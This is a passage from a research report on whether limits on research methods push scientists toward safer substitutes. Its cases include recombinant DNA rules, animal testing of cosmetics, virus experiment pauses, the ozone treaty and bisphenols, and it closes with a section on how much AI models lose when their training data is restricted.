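A broader restriction could follow. NIH asked scientists which research would be impossible without embryonic stem cells and where iPS cells or adult stem cells could replace them. The ISSCR urged NIH to lift the pause, and so did a federation of American biology societies in *FASEB Comments on NIH RFI on hESC Utility* (Randolph, 2026). The Charlotte Lozier Institute, an anti-abortion research group, welcomed the review in *Public Comment* (Louttit, 2026). Comments closed on 24 April, and NIH has not yet announced a decision.

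### New ethical questions

Making iPS cells does not destroy an embryo, but some uses of the cells raise other moral questions. By the time Yamanaka accepted his Nobel Prize in 2012, The Japan Times had reported ethical concerns about the research and worries that treatments would be too expensive.

Scientists can now use stem cells, including iPS cells, to grow structures that resemble early human embryos. These models could reduce the need for real embryos in research. But if a model became similar enough to an embryo, people who object to destroying embryos might also object to destroying the model. *What are the morally relevant features of stem-cell-based embryo models?* (Starr, 2026) describes an ethical framework that Naomi Moris and colleagues have proposed for this research.

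Brain organoids, which scientists can also grow from iPS cells, raise the question of whether laboratory tissue could ever feel pain or become conscious. A rule about where cells come from can't settle that question, because the answer depends on what scientists grow from the cells. Science 2.0's *Brain Organoid Research Shows Science Academia Needs Stronger Ethical Oversight* (2025) calls for closer supervision of brain organoid research.

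## Have limits on laboratory methods in other fields produced safer methods?

Limits on laboratory methods have sometimes produced safer methods, mostly where a workable substitute was already nearly ready. This happened in early genetic engineering and in skin tests for cosmetics. There is much less evidence that the US pause on funding experiments that make viruses more dangerous had this effect. These cases were selected and have no comparison groups, so they show how a limit can redirect research but not how often it does.

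### The pause on recombinant DNA

In 1973, scientists in California found a practical way to join DNA from different organisms and have bacteria copy the result, called recombinant DNA. Biologists hoped that bacteria carrying a human gene could make medicines such as insulin, but the bacterium they used, *Escherichia coli*, also lives in the human gut.

Yi (2025) recounts in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* that the worry had begun two years earlier, when Janet Mertz, a graduate student at Stanford, planned to put genes from a monkey tumour virus into *E. coli*. Robert Pollack, who ran a summer course she attended, feared that the bacteria might spread a cancer-causing gene, and Mertz dropped the plan.

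In July 1974, a committee led by Mertz's supervisor, Paul Berg, asked scientists everywhere to stop two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria resistance to antibiotics that their species did not already resist. The other joined genes from animal viruses to plasmids, the small rings of DNA that carry genes into bacteria. The committee could not enforce its request, but Cook-Deegan's *Do Research Moratoria Work?* reports no known breach. Some industrial work stopped too. Johnson recalled in *Science* in 1983 that his organisation had waited until after the conference the committee called for.

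That conference brought 150 people to Asilomar in California in February 1975. On the day it ended, an NIH committee adopted the conference's draft conclusions as interim rules for federally funded research. This made the limit binding, because scientists who ignored it could lose their grants. In mid-1976, NIH's *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research* replaced the conference's recommendations with stricter rules.

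### Bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory

Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, set out four levels of precautions matched to risk. At the lowest level, scientists had to wear laboratory coats and could not eat at the bench. At the highest, they had to work behind air locks, shower on leaving and filter or burn the exhaust air. A few experiments had to wait, including any with toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous microbes.

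The plan also allowed for biological barriers, such as bacteria too weak to live outside the laboratory and plasmids that could not spread to other bacteria. If tests showed that these barriers worked, laboratories could use lighter physical precautions. This gave scientists a reason to develop safer bacteria, since a laboratory that used them might avoid expensive rebuilding.

Time's *Making a Safer Microbe* reports that the geneticist Roy Curtiss proposed such a bacterium at the meeting and volunteered to make it. His strain, χ1776, could not make a substance it needed to build its cell walls, so scientists had to supply that substance. Detergents, ultraviolet light and the bile salts found in the gut also harmed the strain. Some researchers still wanted to know whether it could survive in people who had lost their normal gut bacteria through illness or antibiotics.

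This is a fairly clear case of redirection, because without the safety concerns scientists would have had little reason to breed a bacterium so easy to kill. Berg and colleagues also recorded an agreement to share improved strains freely, so one laboratory's work could help the rest.

It is less clear that the new strain prevented any harm. Curtiss himself came to believe that experiments with the standard laboratory strain, K-12, were harmless, and he asked NIH to relax its rules on them, according to the National Library of Medicine. NIH lowered its containment standards for a range of experiments in 1978, according to the National Academies. In January 1980 it stopped requiring institutions to file a safety agreement for work with K-12, which made up about 80% of experiments, according to a 1981 report by the US Office of Technology Assessment.

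In the foreword to a memoir by Fredrickson, who directed NIH at the time, the ethicist LeRoy Walters accepts that the research turned out to pose no unique dangers but argues that the precautions were still reasonable when nobody knew the risks. Walters, a former member of the NIH oversight committee, estimates that the episode set the field back by two or three years at most, though he did not measure this against a comparison field.

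Walters thinks the strictness of the 1976 guidelines may have mattered less than the lack of a clear procedure for revising them. Fredrickson writes that the Asilomar rules "paradoxically hobbled determination of the actual risks" because they severely limited experiments.

### The race for human insulin

In the 1970s, people with diabetes injected insulin from cattle and pigs. Three American teams tried to make human insulin in bacteria, and Stern (1995) describes their work in *Incentives and Focus in University and Industrial Research*. Walter Gilbert led a team at Harvard, and William Rutter and Howard Goodman led one at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). The third was Genentech, a company that the UCSF scientist Boyer and the investor Robert Swanson founded in 1976.

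The university teams wanted to copy the natural gene. This meant extracting RNA, which carries a gene's instructions for making a protein, from pancreas tissue and using an enzyme to turn it back into DNA. Genentech instead paid chemists at the City of Hope medical centre to build the gene from its chemical units.

The NIH guidelines required scientists who put natural human DNA into bacteria to use the highest level of containment, which was available almost only in military laboratories for germ warfare research. According to Stern, the guidelines did not cover synthetic genes. The rules differed because natural DNA might carry unknown fragments of animal or virus genes, whereas chemists knew exactly what was in the synthetic genes they built.

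| Team | Source of the human gene | Where the team worked | Result in 1978 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard | Copied from natural RNA | Porton Down, a military research centre in England | Failed because of contaminated material |
| UCSF | Copied from natural RNA | An Eli Lilly facility in France | Failed, partly because of contaminated material |
| Genentech | Built by chemists | California, including a leased warehouse | Succeeded on 24 August |

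Both university teams therefore moved their experiments abroad. Gilbert's Harvard group had a month at Porton Down, where it could meet the strict standard. Axel Ullrich of UCSF went to France, where the containment rules were slightly looser. Both teams' material became contaminated during the preparations or the journey. The Harvard group found out only after much of its work was done, and had too little time left to start again.

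Yi writes that the Harvard team could clone only rat genes in Britain. Stern's account of the trip is more likely, because Gilbert's group had already made rat insulin in bacteria at home and needed maximum containment only for human DNA. Genentech held its press conference on 6 September 1978, as *How to produce ‘marketable and profitable results for the company’* confirms, not in September 1979, as Yi states. Harvard's own containment laboratory began work on Halloween 1978, about two months too late to beat Genentech, according to Gil (1978), in *A Scientific Race*.

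Unlike many stem cell researchers, the university teams couldn't use private money to avoid the rules. The biotechnology company Biogen paid for the Harvard team's trip and Eli Lilly paid for Ullrich's, but any institution that took NIH money for recombinant DNA research had to apply the guidelines to all such projects, whoever funded them. A funding condition that covers the whole institution is much harder to avoid than one that covers only the funded project.

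Genentech was free to ignore the guidelines because they were voluntary for industry, as the Office of Technology Assessment explains. But companies had reasons to comply. If an accident led to a lawsuit, a court would probably treat the guidelines as the proper standard of care, and Congress was considering a law that would bind companies too. Genentech also depended at first on Boyer's university laboratory.

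### Did the rules lead Genentech to synthetic genes?

The rules probably influenced Genentech's choice. Yi writes that Boyer did not want to work in a maximum-containment laboratory and turned to synthetic genes to avoid the guidelines. Arthur Riggs, one of the City of Hope scientists, later said the controversy "actually influenced a change in the plan".

But Genentech had other reasons to use synthetic genes. Before it hired Riggs and the chemist Keiichi Itakura, Boyer had already worked with them on a short piece of synthetic DNA. The method also suited a company better than a university, because biologists could study a copied natural gene to learn how cells control their genes, while a synthetic one was useful mainly for making the protein. Stern argues that this difference in goals explains much of why the universities copied natural genes and Genentech made synthetic ones.

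The substitute was also improving quickly. Har Gobind Khorana's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology announced an artificial gene in 1976, after nine years of work by 24 postdoctoral researchers. They must have started years before the 1974 pause, so it can't explain why they took up the problem. Itakura then cut the time needed to build a gene from years to weeks. In 1977, his team and Boyer's laboratory used a synthetic gene to make somatostatin, a simpler human hormone, in bacteria. Genentech made insulin the following year, although the president of Cetus, a rival company, had predicted in 1977 that it would take at least five years.

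While NIH was restricting one path, it declined to fund another that avoided the hazard. When Riggs and Itakura applied for a grant to make somatostatin, the agency turned them down because it saw too little practical use for the work. Genentech paid for the project with private investment.

Yi concludes that without Asilomar, the race might have had a different winner. That seems fair for Harvard, which Stern thinks might have made human insulin at about the same time as Genentech if its material had been clean. But Harvard would still have been much further from a product. Stern doubts that UCSF could have won even if Ullrich's trip had gone well. The rules may have affected who won more than when patients got the drug. Eli Lilly began to sell the drug in 1983, and by the mid-1990s it made up more than 60% of US insulin sales.

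One incident shows how slow certification can push scientists towards a less safe method. In early 1977, Ullrich used a plasmid that NIH's advisers had approved, but its director had not yet certified, to put the rat insulin gene into bacteria. When the laboratory's leaders learned of the mistake, Ullrich destroyed the bacteria and repeated the work with a certified plasmid. Cook-Deegan describes this second plasmid as technically inferior and less safe. NIH certified the first one that July.

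By 1981, the Office of Technology Assessment knew of three violations of the guidelines, none of which had threatened health or the environment. It warned that this small number might mean either that most scientists complied or that violations went unreported.

### Cosmetics without animal tests

A 2003 EU law gave cosmetics companies years of notice to stop testing on animals. It banned animal testing in the EU of finished cosmetics from September 2004 and of ingredients from March 2009. From 2009 it also banned the sale of products that relied on new animal tests, though this ban was delayed until March 2013 for tests of the kinds of harm that were hardest to study in other ways.

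Reconstructed human skin was the main substitute in tests for skin damage. Technicians grow human skin cells in layers, apply an ingredient and measure how many cells survive. The EU's centre for validating alternative methods endorsed one such test for corrosion, or permanent skin damage, in 1998, and for irritation in 2007. The first endorsement came five years before the law, so the ban did not create the method, but it gave companies a strong reason to finish developing such tests and use them.

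Other effects depend on the whole body. An ingredient may pass through the skin, change in the liver and harm an organ months later, and tests on a patch of skin cells cannot detect that harm. In 2011, experts advising the European Commission estimated that fully replacing animal tests for skin allergy would take another seven to nine years. They could not estimate when animal tests for cancer, reproductive harm or the effects of repeated exposure could be fully replaced.

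The EU let the final stage of the ban take effect in 2013 anyway. It had also begun to fund alternatives, including a €50 million programme on repeated exposure, co-funded with the cosmetics industry. In 2021 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that agrees common test methods, adopted a guideline for assessing skin allergy without animals. The experts had expected this at roughly that time, which suggests the deadline did not greatly speed up the science.

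Where an animal test had no replacement, companies could keep using older ingredients that already had animal data. This avoided new animal tests without producing a new method, and it may have discouraged companies from developing new ingredients.

The EU's ban on selling cosmetics tested on animals made it less attractive to move the tests abroad. In 2016 the EU's highest court ruled that companies could not prove a cosmetic safe in Europe with animal tests done abroad to meet another country's cosmetics rules. But some tests continued abroad because China required them for many imported cosmetics until 2021.

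Animal tests also continued under the EU's own chemicals law, REACH, which can require them for the safety of workers who make and handle an ingredient, even one used only in cosmetics. The European Chemicals Agency told the German company Symrise to test two such sunscreen ingredients on animals. Symrise challenged the decision and lost in the EU's General Court in 2023.

Recent policies try to remove requirements for animal tests. In April 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration announced a plan to phase out its requirement for animal tests of antibody drugs and some other medicines, and NIH said it would give priority to research methods based on human biology. The European Commission has promised a plan for phasing out animal tests of chemicals, and the British government published a strategy for replacing animals in science in November 2025. These steps mostly make it easier to use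 substitutes rather than banning animal tests. They may matter as much as a ban, because a company has little use for a new test that regulators will not accept.

### The pause on dangerous virus experiments

In October 2014, the US government stopped new funding for experiments that it expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or better at spreading between mammals through the air. It asked scientists who already had grants for such work to pause it voluntarily. The pause affected about 20 projects, and NIH later let roughly half of them continue.

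Critics of the experiments had proposed safer ways to study the same viruses, such as comparing strains that already exist in nature, studying single virus proteins that cannot infect anyone, or using computer models. Supporters of the experiments replied that these methods could not always show what a complete virus would do in a living animal. The safer methods could therefore replace the experiments for only some questions.

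The government ended the pause in December 2017 and replaced it with a review of each proposed project. To get funding, scientists had to show that no safer method could answer the same question equally well. That condition gave them a reason to consider alternatives, but no study seems to have examined whether researchers affected by the pause adopted them. Virologists were already using all of these methods, so growth in their use after 2014 would not show that the pause caused it.

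An executive order of May 2025 went further. It required agencies to end federal funding for dangerous experiments of this kind in China, Iran and other countries without adequate oversight, and to suspend such funding in the US until a new policy was ready. It covered more than the three viruses in the earlier pause, and an institution that broke the new rules could lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. That penalty makes the limit hard to ignore, much like NIH's institution-wide rule in the 1970s. But the order set aside no money for safer methods, and its definition of dangerous research was so broad that many scientists were unsure whether it covered their work.

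### What separated the cases

The three limits differed in several ways that could explain their results:

| | Recombinant DNA | Cosmetics tests | Virus experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near substitute | Yes, for making insulin | Yes for skin damage, no for many whole-body effects | For some questions only |
| Clear date | No | Yes | No |
| Public money for alternatives | NIH refused a grant for the synthetic hormone | Yes | None set aside in the 2025 order |
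| Scientists' agreement with the aim | Strong at first, then weaker | Broad, with doubts about the timetable | Divided |

Having a substitute nearly ready seems to have mattered most. Genentech succeeded without a public grant or a fixed timetable because chemists could already build short pieces of DNA. The cosmetics industry had a timetable, public money and a large market to protect, yet it lacked replacements for several kinds of animal test when the ban took full effect.

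A clear end date for a method probably helps when the remaining work on its replacement is mostly development and approval. A company that knows the date can plan its spending, as it could under the ozone treaty. Scientists have no such date during a pause of unknown length.

The form of the rule also mattered. The Asilomar plan let scientists work with lighter precautions if they made their bacteria safer, and the NIH guidelines did not cover synthetic genes, which lacked the feared hazard. Both gave researchers a specific alternative to work towards. The 2014 pause offered no comparable reward to virologists who changed methods, apart from continued access to ordinary funding.

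Scientists followed the rules partly because they agreed with the aim. Cook-Deegan attributes the high compliance in the 1970s first to real fear of an accident and later to fear that a breach would damage public trust in the field. He thinks scientists would probably have complied less if the rules had been more burdensome, less flexible or scientifically suspect. By the end of the decade many scientists no longer believed in the danger, but NIH was already relaxing the rules.

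## What did the ozone treaty do to innovation, and were the substitutes safer?

The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy ozone, led companies and scientists to do much more research on substitutes. Even by the most cautious estimate, the treaty more than doubled the number of patents mentioning them. The substitutes did far less damage to the ozone layer, but many are powerful greenhouse gases, and the treaty's members later agreed to restrict those too.

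### The chemicals and the treaty

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) contain only carbon, chlorine and fluorine. Refrigerator makers first used them in 1928 to replace coolants that were toxic or could catch fire. CFCs were cheap, stable and non-flammable, so manufacturers also put them in spray cans, insulating foam and air conditioners, and electronics companies cleaned microchips with them.

The stability of CFCs also made them dangerous. They last long enough to drift into the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and frees chlorine that destroys ozone. The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer and cataracts. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed this mechanism of ozone loss in 1974. In 1985 scientists reported a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica, which became known as the ozone hole.

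The original *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 1990) required richer countries to halve their production and consumption of CFCs. Later agreements turned this into a full ban (US Environmental Protection Agency, *International Treaties and Cooperation*).

| Agreement | Limit on CFCs in richer countries |
|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | No more than 1986 levels from 1989, then cuts of 20% from 1993 and 50% from 1998 |
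| London, 1990 | Complete phase-out by 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | Complete phase-out by 1996 |

Developing countries that used little of these chemicals had ten extra years to meet the original targets. The treaty did not forbid research on CFCs, but it shrank the market for any improved version.

### Measuring the effect on research

*Induced innovation and international environmental agreements* (Dugoua, 2025) compares chemicals instead of countries because nearly every country eventually joined the treaty. The detailed estimates are in Dugoua's 2023 working paper, which is dated three days before the journal accepted the study. The published abstract has the same conclusions.

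Dugoua listed 14 molecules that scientists and industry experts had considered the best candidates to replace CFCs. She searched for the molecules' names in 2.6 million US patents and 1.8 million scientific articles.

The comparison group came from a US list of hazardous air pollutants, such as benzene and formaldehyde. These chemicals are used in similar industries, but the treaty does not cover them because they are unrelated to ozone depletion. Dugoua chose the 28 whose patent or article counts had followed the trend most similar to that of CFC substitutes before 1987, then compared the two groups using difference-in-differences. Three quarters of the organisations with patents on CFC substitutes had none on the comparison chemicals she checked. This makes it unlikely that companies moved researchers from the comparison chemicals to the substitutes, which would have exaggerated the effect.

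In her main estimate, patents on the substitutes rose by almost 400% and articles by 576%, though she gives the increase in articles as 500% in her introduction. The effect was statistically significant from 1989 for patents and from 1990 for articles, two and three years after the treaty.

| Method | Extra patents a year, 1988–92 | Extra articles a year, 1988–95 |
|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-differences, main estimate | 21 per substitute (almost 400%) | 13 per substitute (576%) |
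| Difference-in-differences, all years included | 17 per substitute (about 300%) | 8 per substitute (about 350%) |
| Synthetic control | 84 in total (135%) | 49 in total (177%) |

The main estimate is probably too high. It leaves out years in which no document mentioned a molecule, and the effect is smaller in the second row, where Dugoua includes them. Both rows also count a patent several times if it mentions several substitutes, which turns 3,270 patents into 5,999 observations.

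The synthetic control method avoids this double counting by treating the 14 substitutes as one group. Dugoua built a weighted average of comparison chemicals that closely matched the group's record up to 1985, then measured how far the two diverged after the treaty. She also repeated the calculation for each comparison chemical as if the treaty had applied to it, and most of the resulting effects were smaller than the one for the substitutes.

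Even a 135% increase is much larger than the effects of energy prices on patents, but the treaty was also a much bigger shock. Dugoua cites a 1983 forecast that just holding CFC production at its 1980 level would raise prices by 500% to 1,000%. If prices had risen that much, a 135% increase in patents would be only 1.4% to 2.7% for every 10% rise in price. That is within the range of Popp's estimates for energy-saving patents and well below what Aghion and colleagues found for clean cars, so the large increase reflects an unusually strong limit rather than unusually responsive researchers.

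The study can't fully separate the treaty's effect from that of other events. In March 1988, six months after countries signed it, scientists showed that CFCs had caused the ozone hole, and public alarm could have pushed companies to act. Dugoua tested this by looking at six substitutes used only in industry, for example in large chillers, where shoppers would not notice them. Patents rose sharply for almost all six, so consumer pressure was probably not the main cause. But the discovery may have led companies to expect stricter rules than the treaty then contained.

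### Did companies already have the substitutes?

Some writers think the treaty succeeded because companies already had replacements. Dialogue Earth, an environmental news site, points out that DuPont, the largest CFC producer, identified the leading substitute, HFC-134a, in 1976 and patented a way of making it in 1980. On this view, the treaty did little to create the technology that made it possible.

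Dugoua agrees that chemists had known about the molecules for decades. They also knew that a good replacement had to resemble a CFC but contain less chlorine. But companies still had to find out whether each molecule was toxic, learn to make it cheaply in large amounts and adapt existing equipment. Some companies had started this work in the late 1970s but gave up around 1981, because they expected the substitutes to cost two to five times as much as CFCs and saw little sign of new regulation.

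The patent record mostly supports Dugoua. Before 1987 there were few patents, and their number was not rising. Patents on HFC-134a then rose from about one a year to about 30 a year in 1987–90, more than a decade after DuPont had identified the compound.

Monthly patent counts rose gradually instead of jumping in late 1987, which suggests that companies had not been hiding finished technology. If they had been, they would have had good reason to patent it as soon as the treaty made it valuable, before a competitor could. Firms with no earlier patents on the substitutes filed 43% of the later patents, and their monthly counts followed much the same trend as those of experienced firms.

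This test isn't conclusive, because a company might reveal its secrets slowly. Within weeks of the treaty, DuPont and its competitor Allied did apply for patents that later inventors cited heavily, which suggests they had a head start. So the molecules were available in 1987, but most of the technology for using them in refrigeration and air conditioning was not. Genentech was in a similar position when it turned to synthetic genes, because chemists already had a method but needed to improve it.

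Companies filed about 96% of the patents, and Dugoua knows of no public programme that paid for this research. The treaty therefore redirected research without the subsidy that economic theory recommends. Large chemical companies could afford the work and expected to sell the results, but that would not be true in every field.

### Why the 1978 aerosol ban did not have this effect

The US had already banned CFCs in "non-essential" spray cans in 1978, as a 1997 OECD paper notes. Canada, Switzerland and the Scandinavian countries introduced similar bans, but patents and articles on the 14 substitutes remained rare.

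Companies could comply with these bans without much research. They switched to pump sprays and roll-on deodorants, which already existed and cost little. Power companies also relied on existing technology under the EU carbon market when they ran gas plants before coal plants. Refrigerators and air conditioners were harder to change because they needed a fluid with particular properties.

The aerosol ban also gave refrigerator makers little reason to prepare for a ban of their own. In 1980 the EPA proposed freezing other uses of CFCs, but industry blocked the proposal.

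Dugoua's counts only partly test the aerosol ban's effect, because the 14 molecules were meant for foams, refrigeration and solvents. Inventors may have designed better spray pumps without mentioning any of these molecules.

### How a modest limit became a ban

The economist Scott Barrett argued in 1994 that countries sign environmental treaties only when compliance is cheap, in which case they would have done much the same without a treaty. Dugoua accepts that the 1987 targets were modest, but argues that they made stricter ones possible, a process often called a ratchet.

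In an invented example, governments will accept a cost of up to $5 for each kilogram of CFCs that industry replaces. Half of all uses would cost $3 a kilogram to replace and the other half $10, so governments agree to a 50% cut. While companies work to meet that target, they find a way to replace the remaining uses for $4 a kilogram. Governments can now agree to a full ban, even though they care no more about the ozone layer than before.

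The treaty's design made this easier. Members had to assess the limits at least every four years, starting in 1990, using the latest scientific, technical and economic information. The decision to tighten the limits in London, reproduced in the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex I*, refers to these assessments. If members could not reach consensus, a two-thirds majority that accounted for at least half of members' consumption could impose deeper cuts on everyone.

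EPA instead attributes the stricter targets to new data showing more damage to the ozone layer than scientists had expected. In the example, this would be like governments accepting a cost of $10 instead of $5. Lower costs and the new data probably both helped. Dugoua's study shows that research increased, but it does not measure how far costs fell or whether lower costs changed the negotiators' minds.

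Phase-outs can also stall under a treaty that tightens over time. Gareau (2010) contrasts the successful phase-out of CFCs with the slow phase-out of methyl bromide, a pesticide covered by the same treaty. Richer countries were supposed to stop using it in 2005, but the treaty allowed exemptions where farmers had no practical alternative. American strawberry growers used these exemptions for about another decade.

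### How trade rules reduced relocation

The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with non-members to make staying outside the treaty unprofitable and so keep production from moving to those countries. Under the current rules in the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4*, members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting CFCs to them in 1993. The treaty also provided for bans on imported products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators, and left open the possibility of bans on goods made with CFCs, such as electronics cleaned with them.

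A company that moved its CFC factory to a non-member would therefore have lost most of its customers. A country could avoid the trade bans without joining only if it showed that it met the same limits. *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation* (Wagner, 2016) models how governments decide when to join a treaty, and Dugoua cites it for the argument that the trade measures encouraged almost every country to take part.

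Since 1991 the treaty's Multilateral Fund has also paid poorer countries' extra costs of switching to substitutes, which can include patent and royalty fees, according to the environmental policy group IGSD (2014). In November 2026 members agreed on a budget of $695 million for the fund for 2027–29, the Ozone Secretariat reports.

These measures did not stop relocation completely. Developing countries had longer to comply, so China and India could legally increase their CFC production in the 1990s, and smugglers sold CFCs in countries that had already banned them.

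Illegal production also continued for years. In 2018 scientists found that emissions of CFC-11 had risen since 2012, although countries had reported almost no production since 2006. Emissions then fell, and researchers attributed about 60% of the decline to China, according to *Major Climate Win* (2021), a report from the environmental campaign group EIA. Scientists discovered the problem because CFCs stay in the air, where instruments can detect them wherever they come from, but most restricted research leaves no such trace.

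Enforcement of the treaty remains incomplete. At their November 2026 meeting, its members discussed why the atmosphere contains more of the greenhouse gas HFC-23 than reported emissions account for. They could not agree on proposals to strengthen the treaty's institutions, including measures against illegal trade.

### Were the substitutes safer?

The first major substitutes were hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which still contain some chlorine and so do some damage to ozone. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) contain no chlorine, as Du Toit (2023) explains in *Strengthening the global regulation of hydrofluorocarbons under the Montreal Protocol*. The table compares a common example of each, using the treaty's values.

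| Chemical | Ozone damage per kilogram (CFC-11 = 1) | Warming per kilogram over 100 years (carbon dioxide = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| CFC-12 | 1 | 10,900 |
| HCFC-22 | 0.055 | 1,810 |
| HFC-134a | 0 | 1,430 |

Kilogram for kilogram, the substitutes were safer for both the ozone layer and the climate. HFC-134a does no direct damage to the ozone layer and causes about an eighth as much warming as the CFC-12 it often replaced. The treaty has phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, and EPA expects the ozone layer to recover fully around the middle of the century.

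But by 2016, HFC consumption was growing by 10% to 15% a year, mainly because companies were replacing CFCs and HCFCs with them and people were buying more cooling equipment, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026). Without new limits, annual HFC emissions would have almost tripled between 2020 and 2050, from the equivalent of 1.45 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide to 4.26 billion.

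Members therefore agreed in 2016 to limit HFCs through the Kigali Amendment, even though HFCs do not deplete ozone. Richer countries must reduce their HFC production and consumption by 85% by 2036, and most developing countries by 80% by 2045. The Ozone Secretariat projects that this will avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. HFC production and consumption peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reports that 176 of the treaty's 198 members had ratified the amendment by November 2026.

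Dugoua's 14 substitutes are seven HCFCs and seven HFCs, all of which the treaty now restricts. The patents that show the treaty redirected research therefore also show research on chemicals that companies later had to replace.

HFCs are a regrettable substitution mainly when compared with the alternatives companies had. In the early 1990s a German manufacturer began selling refrigerators cooled with isobutane, which doesn't harm the ozone layer and does little harm to the climate. Isobutane is flammable, so it suits small refrigerators better than large air-conditioning systems. But a treaty that had taken warming into account from the start would have given companies more reason to solve the flammability problem. Instead, limits on HFCs began only in 2019, about 30 years after patents on them started to rise.

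### Bisphenol A and its relatives

Replacing bisphenol A (BPA) is a clearer failure, because some of the substitutes seem to cause the same kind of harm. Manufacturers have used BPA in hard clear plastic, the linings of food cans and the coating on till receipts. BPA can act like the hormone oestrogen, and animal studies have linked it to reproductive and other problems. Canada, the EU and the US banned it from baby bottles between 2010 and 2012, and the EU restricted it in till receipts from 2020.

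Some manufacturers of "BPA-free" products replaced BPA with close chemical relatives, especially bisphenol S (BPS) and bisphenol F (BPF). In 2015 Johanna Rochester and Ashley Bolden reviewed 32 studies of BPS and BPF and found that they affected hormones in much the same ways as BPA. On average, BPF mimicked oestrogen about as strongly as BPA did, and BPS about a third as strongly.

Most of those studies tested cells in a dish, so they cannot show how much harm people suffer from everyday exposure. But in January 2023 the European Chemicals Agency classed BPS as a substance of very high concern because it is toxic to reproduction and disrupts hormones.

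Regulators still disagree about how dangerous BPA is. In 2023 the EU's food safety agency cut its recommended maximum daily intake by a factor of 20,000, while Germany's risk assessment institute proposed a limit 1,000 times higher than the new one. If BPA does little harm at ordinary doses, replacing it with BPS may have done little harm, but it would also have had very little benefit.

### Why replacements often share the fault

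A chemical's useful and harmful properties can come from the same part of the molecule. Like CFCs, HFCs contain carbon–fluorine bonds, which help make the molecules stable but also absorb heat. BPA, BPS and BPF each have two ring-shaped phenol groups, which manufacturers use to link the molecules into plastics and resins. These groups also help the molecules attach to the body's oestrogen receptors.

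Companies have good commercial reasons to choose a substitute that closely resembles the restricted product. HFC-134a and two of the HCFCs attracted many early patents partly because they behaved so much like CFCs that manufacturers could use them with few changes to their equipment. This complicates the economic theory that research is easier to redirect when the permitted path is a close substitute for the restricted one, because a substitute that works in the same way is also more likely to cause the same harm.

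A rule that restricts a named substance does not by itself require anyone to test the replacement. The US separately required companies to get EPA's approval for substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals, and Dugoua found about 1,000 requests for approval. EPA approved many uses of HFCs because they were better overall than what they replaced. In 2015 it tried to withdraw some of those approvals because HFCs warm the climate. A federal court ruled in 2017 that EPA could not use the law on ozone-depleting chemicals to make companies that had already switched to HFCs replace them, because HFCs do not deplete ozone. Congress had to pass a separate law in 2020 to phase down HFCs.

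Another approach is to restrict a whole family of chemicals at once. An EU law adopted in December 2024 bans BPA in food packaging, along with any other bisphenol that regulators have classified as hazardous. This makes it harder to switch to BPS, but less-studied bisphenols remain legal until there is enough evidence to classify them as hazardous too.

The Montreal Protocol limits harm more directly. Within each group of chemicals, it multiplies the amount of each chemical by its ozone-depleting potential and caps the total, so a country can use more of a less harmful one. The Kigali Amendment does the same with warming. Both formulas reward companies for finding substitutes that cause less of the measured harm, but they don't count other harms. HFC-134a, a strong greenhouse gas, would have scored zero for ozone damage in 1987. One of its replacements, HFO-1234yf, now common in car air conditioning,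 causes very little warming but breaks down in the air into trifluoroacetic acid, which builds up in water and lasts for a very long time. Regulators are still assessing how harmful the acid is.

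## How much capability do AI models lose when their training data is restricted?

AI models lose almost no measurable general ability when developers exclude websites that have opted out, although they lose some specialist knowledge. They lose more when trained only on openly licensed text, and more still when trained with strong privacy guarantees. Removing text about dangerous biology has little effect on scores on ordinary tests and makes a model harder to misuse, unless someone supplies the missing information later.

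Researchers can train the same model twice, with and without the restricted data, and compare the results, so these estimates do not need a comparison country or chemical. They measure how much capability a limit removes, but not how companies would respond to it.

### Websites that opt out

Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to tell automated crawlers which pages to avoid. Since mid-2023, many have used it to ask crawlers that collect text for AI companies to stay away. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) measured what they call the "data compliance gap", the difference in performance between a model trained on all the available data and one trained without the sites that opted out.

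They started with a large collection of educational web pages and removed the pages from every site that blocked AI crawlers as of January 2025, even if the pages had been collected years earlier. This left 8% fewer tokens, the words and parts of words that a language model processes. They then trained one model on each version of the data, using 100 billion tokens for each. Both models had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers, such as weights, that training adjusts).

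Across ten benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, the compliant model averaged 42.8% and the other 42.5%. The compliant model's lead comes entirely from one language puzzle test, where it scored 57.5% against 52.2%. Without that test, it trails by 41.1% to 41.4%. Both differences are small enough to be chance. Some of the tests were also too hard to reveal a loss. On one with five possible answers per question, both models scored about 20%, the score expected from guessing.

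The compliant model did do worse on more specialised tests, which covered facts from tables and lists, and false claims written to mislead AI models. To test the effect of blocking particular subjects, Fan and colleagues took a compliant model already trained on 1.6 trillion tokens and trained it on another 100 billion, with or without some of the blocked sites. Adding medical sites raised its score on one biomedical test from 61.4% to 63.0%, and on a test of health and science claims from 44.5% to 46.9%. Adding news sites or maths and science sites brought no consistent gain. However, the medical sites held about 10 billion tokens and each of the other groups less than 1.5 billion, so the medical gap may partly reflect how much text was missing.

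The researchers also tested what would happen if the entire news industry opted out. They removed 1,158 news publishers, which accounted for another 4% of the tokens, and the average score was still 42.6%. The model did no worse on questions about politics and recent changes, probably because other sites repeat the news.

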